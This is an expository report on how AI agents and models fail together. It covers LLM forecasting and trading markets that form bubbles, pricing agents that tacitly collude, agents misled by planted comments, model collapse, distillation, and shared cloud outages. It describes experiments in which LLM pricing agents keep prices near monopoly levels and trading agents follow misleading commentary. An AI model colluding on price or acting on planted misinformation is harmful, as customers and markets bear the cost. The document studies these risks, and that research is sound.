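Agents in the same market influence each other through prices, even if they never exchange messages. Researchers can fill one simulated market with copies of one model and another with several different models, keeping everything else the same. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study speculative bubbles, in which an asset's price rises far above its value.

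### A market made of forecasts

Saxena and colleagues repeated a 2008 experiment with language models in place of human volunteers. Six agents each advise a pension fund and forecast the price of the same asset for 50 periods. The agents don't buy or sell anything themselves. The experiment assumes that a fund buys more when its adviser forecasts a higher price, which leads to this rule:

Price = (average forecast of the next period's price + 3) / 1.05

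The 3 is the average dividend per period, and 1.05 reflects the 5% interest that the funds could earn at a bank. The asset's fundamental value, meaning its value based on dividends alone, is 60, because 60 in the bank would also earn 3 per period. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so forecasts are largely self-fulfilling, with a slight pull back toward 60.

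The agents know the dividend and the interest rate, so they can work out that the value is 60. They don't know the price rule or each other's forecasts. An agent earns 1,300 points for an exact forecast, less for a close one, and nothing if it is off by 7 or more. No forecast can exceed 1,000.

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. Defining a bubble by the average price instead gave almost the same classification of the markets.

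They first ran 188 markets that each held six copies of one model. Of the 15 models they tested, four formed bubbles in every run and ten never did. The remaining model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, formed bubbles in 40% of its runs. The human volunteers in 2008 had formed them in five of six markets.

The models that formed bubbles tended to be of middling ability. Weaker models extended price trends too cautiously to start a bubble, and most of the strongest ones worked out the value of 60 and kept to it. Qwen3-14B formed a bubble in all 20 runs with step-by-step reasoning turned on, but in none of the 40 runs with it turned off.

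### Six models in one market

Saxena and colleagues then built a market from six different models. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, always formed bubbles on their own. The other four (R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini) never did. The mixed market formed a bubble in 26 of 50 runs, or 52% (95% confidence interval 39% to 65%).

In 30% of the runs, the price stayed close to 60 throughout. In 12%, the market was fairly calm for the first 25 periods before a bubble formed, so a calm start did not rule one out. Making the models' answers less random didn't make the market predictable. At the lowest randomness setting, 11 of 20 runs formed bubbles.

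Whether mixing helped depends on the comparison. Compared with a market of Qwen3-14B agents, it cut the chance of a bubble from 100% to 52%. Compared with a market of Gemini-3-Flash agents, it raised the chance from zero to 52%. A fairer comparison uses all six of the single-model markets. The table imagines six separate markets that either hold one model each or all hold the same mixture:

| | One model in each market | All six models in every market |
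|---|---|---|
| Average number of markets with a bubble | 2 | 3.1 |
| Chance that no market has a bubble | 0% | 1% |
| Chance that at least three do | 0% | 69% |
| Chance that all six do | 0% | 2% |

When the models are mixed, two markets are no longer certain to fail, but the other four gain a risk of unpredictable failure. One trial of each single-model market would show where bubbles will form, but a trial of the mixture would reveal little about the next one.

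The higher average generalizes less well than the loss of predictability. If four of the six models had formed bubbles on their own, a 52% rate would have been an improvement. Saxena and colleagues tested only one such mixture, and they conclude that some mixed markets, but not all, give variable results.

### Why steady models joined the bubbles

The two bubble-forming models could hardly have produced these bubbles alone. A price of 300 requires an average forecast of 312. If the four steady models had kept forecasting 60, the other two would have had to forecast 816 on average. In some runs, prices rose well above 650, which is roughly the highest level possible if just Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60. At least one of them must have changed its forecasts in those runs.

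This happens because the payoffs reward following the trend in a bubble. When the price is 300, an agent that forecasts 60 earns nothing, while one that follows the trend and misses by 3.5 earns 975 points. Following the trend is sensible for each agent, but it pushes the price further from the asset's value. Models that behave differently in a calm market can therefore behave alike in a bubble, and the market loses much of its response diversity when it would be most useful.

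The forecasting errors show the same partial convergence. In the mixed market, 41% of the agents' average squared error came from the error in their average forecast. For six independent, unbiased forecasters of equal accuracy, that share would be about 17%, because averaging would cancel most of their individual errors.

To see how a steady model adapts, Saxena and colleagues placed one in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Every one of these markets formed bubbles, but the newcomer changed their shape:

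| Sixth agent | Its average earnings per period | Average earnings of the five Qwen agents | Periods for the price to reach its peak | Periods for the price to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | Not given | Not given | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Both newcomers started by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash soon began basing its forecasts on what it predicted the other agents would forecast. It earned more than the Qwen agents, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini first blended the trend with the fundamental value and only later relied on the trend alone. It earned less than the Qwen agents, but its cautious forecasts slowed the price's rise.

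A firm that chose between these two models by their earnings would pick the one that made the market more volatile. It would have no reason to hold the volatility against the model, because the harm is spread across everyone in the market.

Part of Gemini-3-Flash's advantage may have come from its training data. It sometimes mentioned the price rule, which the researchers had not given it. When asked, both it and GPT-5 Mini could identify the 2008 experiment. Saxena and colleagues doubt that this explains their main results, since no model could recall how high the original bubbles had gone, and Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognizing the experiment.

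### Markets in which agents trade shares

In the forecasting market, an agent that knows a price is too high has no way to profit from it, whereas in a real market it could sell. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran markets in which agents buy and sell shares, so their study is a useful comparison, though not an exact replication. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share is always worth 14, and agents are told this in their instructions.

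Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models, first in markets of 20 identical agents and then in markets of 24 agents divided equally between two models. They measured mispricing as the average squared gap between the price and 14, so a score of 100 corresponds to a typical gap of 10. The table gives six of the models:

| Model | Mispricing alone | Mispricing in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 99.8 |
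| GPT-4o Mini | 106.0 | 53.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.6 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

As in the forecasting experiment, mixing models moved some of the failure from bad markets to good ones. The mixed markets were more accurate than single-model markets for five of the six models that had mispricing above 18 on their own, and less accurate for seven of the other eight, which had mispricing below 9.

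Mixing models slightly reduced mispricing overall this time, with the average across the 14 models falling from 25 to 20. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because a few bubble-prone models account for most of both averages, and Ouyang and Sui give no margins of error. Some mixed markets were about as mispriced as a market with only the worse of their two models would have been.

The trading rules may have limited what steady agents could do when the price was too high. The rules banned short selling, which means selling borrowed shares, so once a steady agent had sold its four shares, it could do nothing more to push the price down.

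The agents' instructions mattered as well as their models. When Ouyang and Sui told every agent to rely less on price trends and more on fundamental value, bubbles became smaller. When they encouraged every agent to chase trends, bubbles grew. Shared instructions could therefore stabilize or destabilize a market of different models.

### When every agent reads the same commentary

Agents can also move together because they have received the same information. Ross and colleagues tested the effect of information in markets that mixed agents running on one model family with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The researchers varied the share of language-model agents from 0% to 100% and measured how far the price was from the true value.

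When agents had sound information, more agents made prices more accurate. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking matched how strongly each model traded in response to such a gap. Reacting alike helped here because the reaction was correct.

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value of the asset was 25–30% too high. An agent that believed the comments would have valued an asset worth 120 at roughly 90 and sold it at a price of 100. In markets made up entirely of agents, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order moved the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders,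 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did when the comments were misleading.

Each of these markets held only one model family, so they do not test the effect of mixing families. In the researchers' theory, mixing wouldn't remove errors that come from information every agent shares. It might still help a little, because some of the three families reacted less badly than others. But all three did much worse than random traders, so a mixture of them would probably have failed too.

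Ross and colleagues compared different models in the seven-model test they used to estimate the variance floor. Pairs of more capable models traded more alike, and coming from the same provider made no detectable difference.

The finding about capability is better supported than the one about providers. The models came from a list of eight, two from each of four companies, so only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider, and a test with so few could easily miss a moderate effect. The 21 pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so the evidence on capability is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

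### Setting prices against rivals

Similar behavior can harm customers when the agents set prices for competing firms. If every agent keeps its price high and expects the others to do the same, the firms can earn almost as much as a monopoly without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. Collusion might be harder if the firms used different models, because each agent would find its rivals less predictable.

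In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this with four firms that sold similar products over 200 periods. Each firm used the cheapest model offered by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Lee ran 20 markets for each model alone, 20 for each pair of models, and 20 for all four together. Each product costs 1.00 to make. The competitive price is 1.33, and the price that maximizes the firms' joint profit is 2.05.

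The table uses two scores. On the profit score, 0 means that firms earn what they would under competition and 1 means that they earn what a monopoly would. On the customer score, 1 means that customers do as well as under competition and 0 means that they do as badly as under a monopoly. The columns for uniform markets average the results of the same models when each had a market to itself:

| Models in the market | Profit score, mixed | Profit score, uniform | Customer score, mixed | Customer score, uniform |
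|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

Mixing models had no clear overall effect on profits. The average score was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with all four models had clear evidence of less collusion, and after correction for the number of comparisons, that result was significant on only one of Lee's two tests.

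Mixing models looks better for customers, who did clearly better in five of the seven mixed markets and about the same in the other two. The customer and profit scores differ largely because of GPT. When all four firms used GPT, the average price drifted up to 2.62. That is higher than even a monopoly should charge, so it hurt both firms and customers, but it looks like an absence of collusion on the profit score. Prices were much lower when GPT shared a market with other models. Lee did not test the differences in customer scores for statistical significance, and in five of the mixed runs firms sold below cost, which real firms couldn't do for long.

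Which models were in a market mattered more than how many there were. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and stopped cutting its price after about 30 periods, so markets that included it tended to settle at high prices. GPT kept adjusting its price, so only 11 of the 100 markets that included it reached a stable price, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Among the markets without GPT, mixed ones settled about as often as uniform ones.

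In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek firms, DeepSeek profited more than Gemini from the high prices Gemini set. The DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini firms 1.85. This difference was enough to give DeepSeek a profit score of 0.87 and Gemini one of 0.59. A regulator looking for the most profitable firm would have found one that was following its rivals' prices down.

Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs using models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs using the same model.

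Differences in firms' goals or information may disrupt collusion more than differences in their models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran markets with two agents based on a DeepSeek model. When the researchers told both agents to value future profits, prices settled 22% above the competitive level. When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, the figure was 7%. When the researchers instead replaced one agent's model with a version less than half the size, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

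Keppo and colleagues also report that prices were 10% above the competitive level when one agent valued future profits and the other cared only about the current period. Prices were 22% above it when both agents valued future profits, and at the competitive level when neither did. The mixed market's result was close to the 11% average of the two uniform markets. By the standard used for the bubble markets, this kind of variety averaged the two behaviors and did not reduce collusion any further.

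### What toy markets can show

These experiments can show that an outcome is possible and how it happens. Saxena and colleagues showed that four steady models can join in with two unstable ones, though it would have been reasonable to expect the four to calm the two. The payoff rule in their experiments explains why. But the 52% bubble rate applies only to those six models under those rules. With six agents, each forecast makes up a sixth of the average, whereas most traders in a large market have almost no effect on the price. Exchanges can also halt trading, which no one in these markets could do.

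The choice of models also limits these findings. Many of the models that Saxena and colleagues and Ouyang and Sui tested were small or dated from 2024 and 2025. Lee used newer ones, but only the cheapest from each provider, with reasoning set as low as possible. The strongest models of late 2026 might recognize a bubble sooner, but they might also be better at profiting from one, as Gemini-3-Flash was.

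Newer and larger models don't necessarily make a market work better. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro in an auction where 11 buyers and 11 sellers make each other offers. This is the closest of these experiments to bargaining, though all the traders in each market used the same model. Human traders in a classic 1962 experiment with the same design quickly approached the competitive price, but none of the models fully did so. By the fifth and last round, the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, had captured 91% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67% for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 agents often changed their offers by only a cent at a time and ran out of time before agreeing on a price.

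These auctions also make evidence of collusion harder to interpret. If agents can fail to reach the competitive price because they bargain badly, high prices alone don't prove collusion.

Nobody chooses the mix of models in a market. A trading firm can choose which models it runs, but it doesn't know which ones its competitors use, and they may switch without notice. The firm could still test its agent against several plausible groups of rivals, including some that chase trends. If it tested Gemini-3-Flash only against copies of itself, the model would appear safe because it would forecast 60 every time.

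## Models trained on one another's output

Trading agents affect each other within minutes, but models can also affect each other over months or years, because people publish text that models wrote and companies train new models on text from the internet. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) cites an estimate that AI generates up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. One company's model can therefore pick up an error from another's even if the two never exchange a message.

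### How rare content disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which models' output pollutes the training data of the next generation, which then learns a distorted picture of reality. At first, models lose rare content. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

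Suppose that 10,000 documents include two about a rare disease and 5,000 about sport. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 10,000 new documents, the next model learns from those, and so on. The number of documents about the disease stays the same on average but varies by chance, and once it reaches zero, no later model can learn about the disease. The chance of this is 14% after one round, 54% after five and 71% after ten. The number of sport documents typically changes by only about 50 per round, so the topic is in no danger of disappearing.

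Real models also make errors that don't come from chance. A model may be too simple to represent its data, such as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, or its training method may favor some patterns over others.

Using several models doesn't protect against losing information by chance. If four models each learned perfectly from 2,500 of the documents and each wrote 2,500 new ones, their combined output would be just as likely to leave out the disease as a single model's. Any benefit from variety has to come from reducing the other kinds of error.

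### Ten rounds with up to 16 models

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models resist collapse better than one. They divided about 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and wrote continuations of those passages. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled all this output, divided it among the copies again, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They ran the experiment with two model families, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-2.

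Each group's score was its models' average perplexity on human-written text. A perplexity of 30 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

A single model had the lowest average perplexity over the first three rounds for OPT and the first two for GPT-2, but groups of four did best over all ten rounds. When Hodel and West extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

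Adding models eventually stops helping because each has too little data to learn from. A group of four has 200,000 tokens per model, but a group of 16 has only 50,000, so its models predict the test text poorly from the start. But models trained on different data specialize, and together they can represent a wider range of text than one model can. This advantage takes several rounds to outweigh the shortage of data. The ten-round average includes the early rounds, which favor a single model, so the best number of models in the tenth round alone may be higher than four.

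The mechanism is uncertain. When Hodel and West trained one fresh OPT model on text from a single-model group and another on text from a group of 16, the two performed about equally well, so the larger group had not simply written better text. They propose that the same text can help one model and harm another, depending on whether it is closer to the truth than what the model has already learned. Some of the decline may also be ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data. An OPT model repeatedly retrained on the same human-written text declined by a comparable amount.

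### What changed in the revised version

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, emphasized that the benefit of diversity peaks and then declines. It left open where the peak would be for larger models.

In the revised version, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to 16 when Hodel and West used a GPT-2 model almost three times as large. They tested no more than 16, so the true optimum could be higher. The larger model started out better but collapsed more severely than the smaller one when it trained only on its own output. Groups of 16 models, however, benefited from the larger size.

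Hodel and West attribute this to scaling up both models and data, but in the GPT-2 experiments model size was responsible. More text alone slightly reduced the single model's perplexity and lowered the best number of models. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) likewise found that larger models generally degrade more when synthetic (model-generated) data differ substantially from real data.

### When human text keeps entering

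In the main experiment, each round's output replaced all the earlier text. Companies are more likely to keep their old data and add to it, as Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft did in the model families that Vu and colleagues examined.

Keeping old data makes a large difference. Suppose that fitting a simple statistical model to one batch of data introduces a random error with variance v. If each new batch replaces the last, the errors add up to nv after n rounds. If the batches accumulate instead, the batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the data. It therefore shifts the result by only 1/i as much, which multiplies the variance by 1/i²:

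Error after n rounds = v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each new batch of data is added to the earlier ones, the error after ten rounds is 1.55v, compared with 10v if each batch replaces the last. It never exceeds 1.64v (π²/6 times v), however many rounds follow. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves that the error stays bounded for linear models, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to a broader class. *Position* (2025) points out that collapse isn't inevitable even though the share of real data falls toward zero as synthetic data accumulate.

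*Strong Model Collapse* appears to contradict this, because it finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. The papers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts only errors that grow without limit as collapse, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data. A model whose error levels off at 1.64v has collapsed by the second standard but not by the first.

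Even a little human text can restore what models have lost. In the rare disease example, if each round's documents include a random tenth of the originals, a vanished topic has a 19% chance of returning in the next round. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

Hodel and West also added 10% original text in each round. This slowed the collapse, but the number of models had a larger effect. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, found less benefit from variety. Wang trained GPT-2 models on text from one, three or five other models, with the total amount held constant. When all the text was synthetic, using several sources lowered perplexity by about 2 points, which was barely significant on a one-sided test. When half the text was human, the benefit disappeared. Diversity may therefore help most against collapse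 when human text is scarce.

### How far the experiments resemble real providers

The models in these experiments are tiny compared with commercial ones, and the experiments did not filter training data, as companies can. Hodel and West's models also generated text by searching for the most likely continuation, which tends to leave out rare content even when a model has learned it. They also tried more random methods, and the number of models remained more important.

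Dividing a fixed dataset among models is a poor simulation of competition between AI providers, because OpenAI can still use the same Wikipedia articles after Google trains a model on them. Vu and colleagues found that the training data of early GPT, Llama and PaLM models overlapped substantially because all drew on sources such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A new provider therefore doesn't leave the others with less text, so the main reason 16 models initially did worse than four would not apply.

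Hodel and West ran three smaller comparisons that come closer to a real market:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| One model, or two identical models, trained on the whole dataset | The second model did not prevent collapse |
| Two models trained on the same half of the data, or on different halves | Different halves gave consistently lower perplexity |
| Two models from one family, or one OPT and one GPT-2, trained on the same data | The mixed pair had consistently lower perplexity |

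The comparison of families is probably the most relevant to providers, whose models learn from similar text but have different histories. It suggests that a second provider can slow collapse if its model is really different, while the comparison of identical models suggests that a near copy adds little. None of these tests used more than two models, so they can't show whether the benefit keeps growing as more are added.

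The main experiment also measured diversity by counting models. After the first round, every model trained on a random share of the same pool, so 16 models could have become more alike while the count stayed at 16.

Vu and colleagues observed this kind of convergence. They trained one model on math problems and two on different sets of science questions, then retrained all three for 15 generations. Without shared output, a science model had a loss (a measure of error) of about 3 on the math problems, while the math model's was about 2. When half of each generation's data came from the three models' pooled output, the science model's loss also fell to about 2. The models learned material missing from their own training, but they also became more alike.

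### Distillation between providers

Companies can also deliberately train on a rival's output through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also notes that distillation is a normal way for companies to make smaller versions of their own models.

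In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation campaigns since at least late 2024. The six include Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the main open-weight suppliers in Databricks' index. An organization that uses one of their models alongside Claude or GPT may therefore gain less variety than it expects.

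Even partial copying can remove most of the difference between two models over successive generations. Suppose each new model from a company takes 70% of its behavior from the company's previous model and 30% from a rival's model, which stays the same. The gap between the company's model and the rival's shrinks by 30% each generation, so only 17% of it remains after five. If the company also adds new differences worth 10% of the original gap each generation, for instance by using its own experts' data, the gap levels off at a third of its original size.

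Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, looked for signs of copying in how 18 models from eight providers used software tools for customer service. They focused on habits that a task doesn't require, such as an extra check before canceling a flight. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored 82.7% for similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost the same as Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 (83.0%) and well above GPT-5 (76.1%).

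That similarity doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled Claude, but distillation can have this effect. When Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 200 examples of Claude's work, its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to a DeepSeek model fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

Models with similar habits don't necessarily make similar errors. On tasks that both models solved, Kimi-K2 and Claude agreed on 66% of optional tool choices, compared with 20% for GPT-5 and Claude. On tasks that both failed, Kimi-K2 agreed with Claude on only 36%, slightly less than it agreed with GPT-5 on the tasks those two failed (39%). Distillation may have copied style more thoroughly than mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a weak correlation between the errors of leading and open-weight models, which would fit this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

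Models that learn from the same teacher can also become more like each other. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), 20 models distilled from one teacher differed very little, but they had also started out identical. Models that start out different can still move toward a teacher. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), distillation made the models' answers more similar to the teacher's, raising similarity from 0.79 to 0.86 for a Qwen model and from 0.81 to 0.87 for a Llama model.

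Using several teacher models may not help much, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different companies' models often give very similar answers even to open-ended questions.

Providers have a commercial reason to resist distillation, and doing so could also preserve some variety among models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90% to 99%. Those methods can't stop companies from training on Claude's output that users have published.

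## Shared infrastructure beneath different providers

Two models that have never learned from each other can still stop working in the same minute if they depend on the same data center. Every model service runs on top of other services, most of which its customers never deal with directly:

| Layer | What it does | How two AI providers could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Perform the model's calculations | Both buy chips from Nvidia |
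| Cloud region | Rents out computers, storage and databases in one geographic area | Both rent from Amazon in Northern Virginia |
| Network services | Direct users to a website, deliver its pages and block attacks | Both use Cloudflare |
| Identity systems | Check who is logging in | Both let customers sign in with the same outside account |
| Software libraries | Supply ready-made code | Both install the same faulty update |

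A fault in a cloud region or network service can take both providers offline within minutes. A chip shortage is a slower problem because it limits growth but doesn't switch off the chips already in use.

Customers can also add shared layers themselves. A company that buys two developers' models through Amazon's Bedrock service relies on one cloud and one login system for both. If it instead buys the same model from two clouds, it is better protected against outages but not against the model's errors.

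### How much a shared component matters

Suppose two services are each down 0.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.0025% of the time (0.005 × 0.005), or about 13 minutes a year. If both rely on the same component, and it is down 0.1% of the time, they are down together at least 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year.

The component causes only a fifth of each service's downtime. Each is down for roughly another 0.4% of the time because of its own faults, and those faults overlap just 0.0016% of the time. The shared component plays the same role as the questions that defeat every model in Chen's formula, so adding a third service barely helps:

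| | Two services both down | Three services all down |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 13 minutes a year | 4 seconds a year |
| Shared component | 8.9 hours a year | 8.8 hours a year |

### Amazon, October 2025

A single fault can cause several years' worth of expected downtime. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one that disrupted the company's Northern Virginia region for fourteen and a half hours on October 19 and 20, 2025.

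DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Computers find it through DNS, the internet's address book. One program regularly writes new lists of DynamoDB's addresses, and three independent copies of another program install them, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

Amazon ran three copies for reliability, but that night two of them interfered with each other and caused the fault. One had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but it was running far behind, and before it finished, the other installed a much newer list. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one. The other copy, which was clearing out old lists, deleted that one and left DynamoDB with no address.

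Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but by then the failure had spread. Amazon's system for launching virtual servers holds a temporary lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out, which added more work to the queue. The system recovered only after engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of it.

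The resulting backlog delayed the network settings of new servers, so automatic health checks failed on working equipment. Amazon's software then took some of it out of service, and engineers had to turn off this automatic failover to restore the capacity.

Some backups worked. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But a company that had planned to launch backup servers in Northern Virginia could not rely on doing so. Backups in other regions didn't always help either, because some customers could not log in to Amazon's control panel even for those regions.

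Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned but still locked out legitimate users. Amazon had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it. A company that switches AI models only when one goes offline has the same gap, because it would keep using a model that stays online but gives wrong answers.

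### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare delivers web pages and blocks attacks for about 20% of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare (2025) traces the November 18 outage to a change in database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate entries, which enlarged a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize automated visitors. The software that read the file could handle up to 200 entries, and it crashed when the file grew from its usual 60 or so to more than 200.

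Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network every few minutes so that it can respond quickly to new attacks, and the faulty version spread just as quickly. The main disruption lasted about three hours, and full recovery took more than two hours after that.

The company was running two versions of its traffic software, and neither handled the file correctly. The newer version returned error pages. The older one kept working but gave every visitor the lowest score, so websites that blocked likely bots also blocked real people. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, different versions failed on the same input, although here they failed in different ways.

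A rapid update had also caused the global IT outage of July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*), bringing banks and airports to a halt (Android Central, 2025, *Massive AWS outage took down the internet for several hours*). The affected organizations were in different industries and countries, but they all used the same security program on the same operating system. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, so an organization with a mixture of operating systems could keep some of its machines running. Although the incident did not involve AI models, it shows how a software monoculture can cause organizations with little else in common to fail at the same time.

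### Which AI services went down together

Amazon did not name any AI customers in its account of the October outage, so the evidence comes from the AI companies and the press. Perplexity's chief executive said during the outage that "the root cause is an AWS issue", as NDTV reported. OpenAI also reported disruptions that day, according to Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025).

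In November, the Cloudflare outage affected OpenAI's ChatGPT and its video app, Sora. TechRepublic's *Cloudflare Outage Hits Major Websites* reports that OpenAI's status page attributed the trouble to a third party. The evidence that the outage affected Claude is weaker. SiliconANGLE writes only that Claude "reportedly" had problems, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) includes it, along with ChatGPT and Character AI, in a list from Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints. Those complaints don't establish why people had trouble reaching a service.

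If Cloudflare caused each outage, a company that used ChatGPT and kept Claude as a backup could have lost access to both that morning. That would have been a shared failure for the two providers, whereas the failure inside Amazon a month earlier was a cascade. The models may have kept running throughout, because Cloudflare's fault blocked the route between users and websites.

### When users switch and overload the next provider

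A backup provider can also fail because too many people turn to it at once. Suppose several AI providers of equal size can each handle 40% more traffic than usual. If there are four and one fails, its users raise the load on each of the others by a third, which they can handle. If there are three, the load on each of the remaining two rises by half, and both become overloaded.

In general, if a provider with a share s of all traffic fails and a fraction f of its users move to the others in proportion to their size, then:

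Increase in the others' load = f × s/(1−s)

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of spending. If it also handled 55% of traffic and failed, and all its customers switched, the other providers would have to handle 2.2 times their usual load. With 30% spare capacity, they would be overloaded once about a quarter of those customers had switched. A market with more equal shares would be less vulnerable. If five providers each had 20% of the traffic and one failed, the load on the others would rise by only 25%, even if all its customers switched.

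The number of customers who could switch immediately is uncertain. Many businesses already pay more than one provider, but moving a working system to another model often takes weeks. Automatic switching makes a sudden surge in demand more likely because it removes that delay.

Programs that repeat failed requests can make an overload worse, because they send extra requests when the service is least able to handle them. If half of all requests fail and a program tries each one up to three times, 100 original requests become 175 (100 + 50 + 25).

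The operators' accounts describe this kind of overload within a single company. After Cloudflare fixed the faulty file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed its control panel for most of an hour. Amazon's lease system also collapsed under a backlog, and its automatic failover removed working equipment that customers needed. These cases make it plausible that an overload could spread between rival AI providers, but neither is an example of that.

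When two AI services fail within an hour of each other, the cause could be a shared supplier, an overload caused by users switching services, or chance. A shared component would tend to take both down at almost the same moment, whereas an overload should follow a rise in traffic at the service that fails later. To confirm an overload, investigators would need the second provider's records to check that the extra requests arrived before the fault and came from users of the first service.

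### When outages coincide

Even engineers with full access to their own systems can mistake a coincidence for a link between failures. Cloudflare hosts its public status page on another company's equipment so that the page can stay up during a Cloudflare outage. When the page also went down during the November outage, some Cloudflare staff suspected that an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems, but the timing was a coincidence.

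Separate outages can also occur close together. Microsoft's Azure cloud failed in October 2025 as well, because of a configuration change, according to OPB's *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare all had major outages within two months, but each traced its outage to a different fault in its own systems.

In a larger cluster between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

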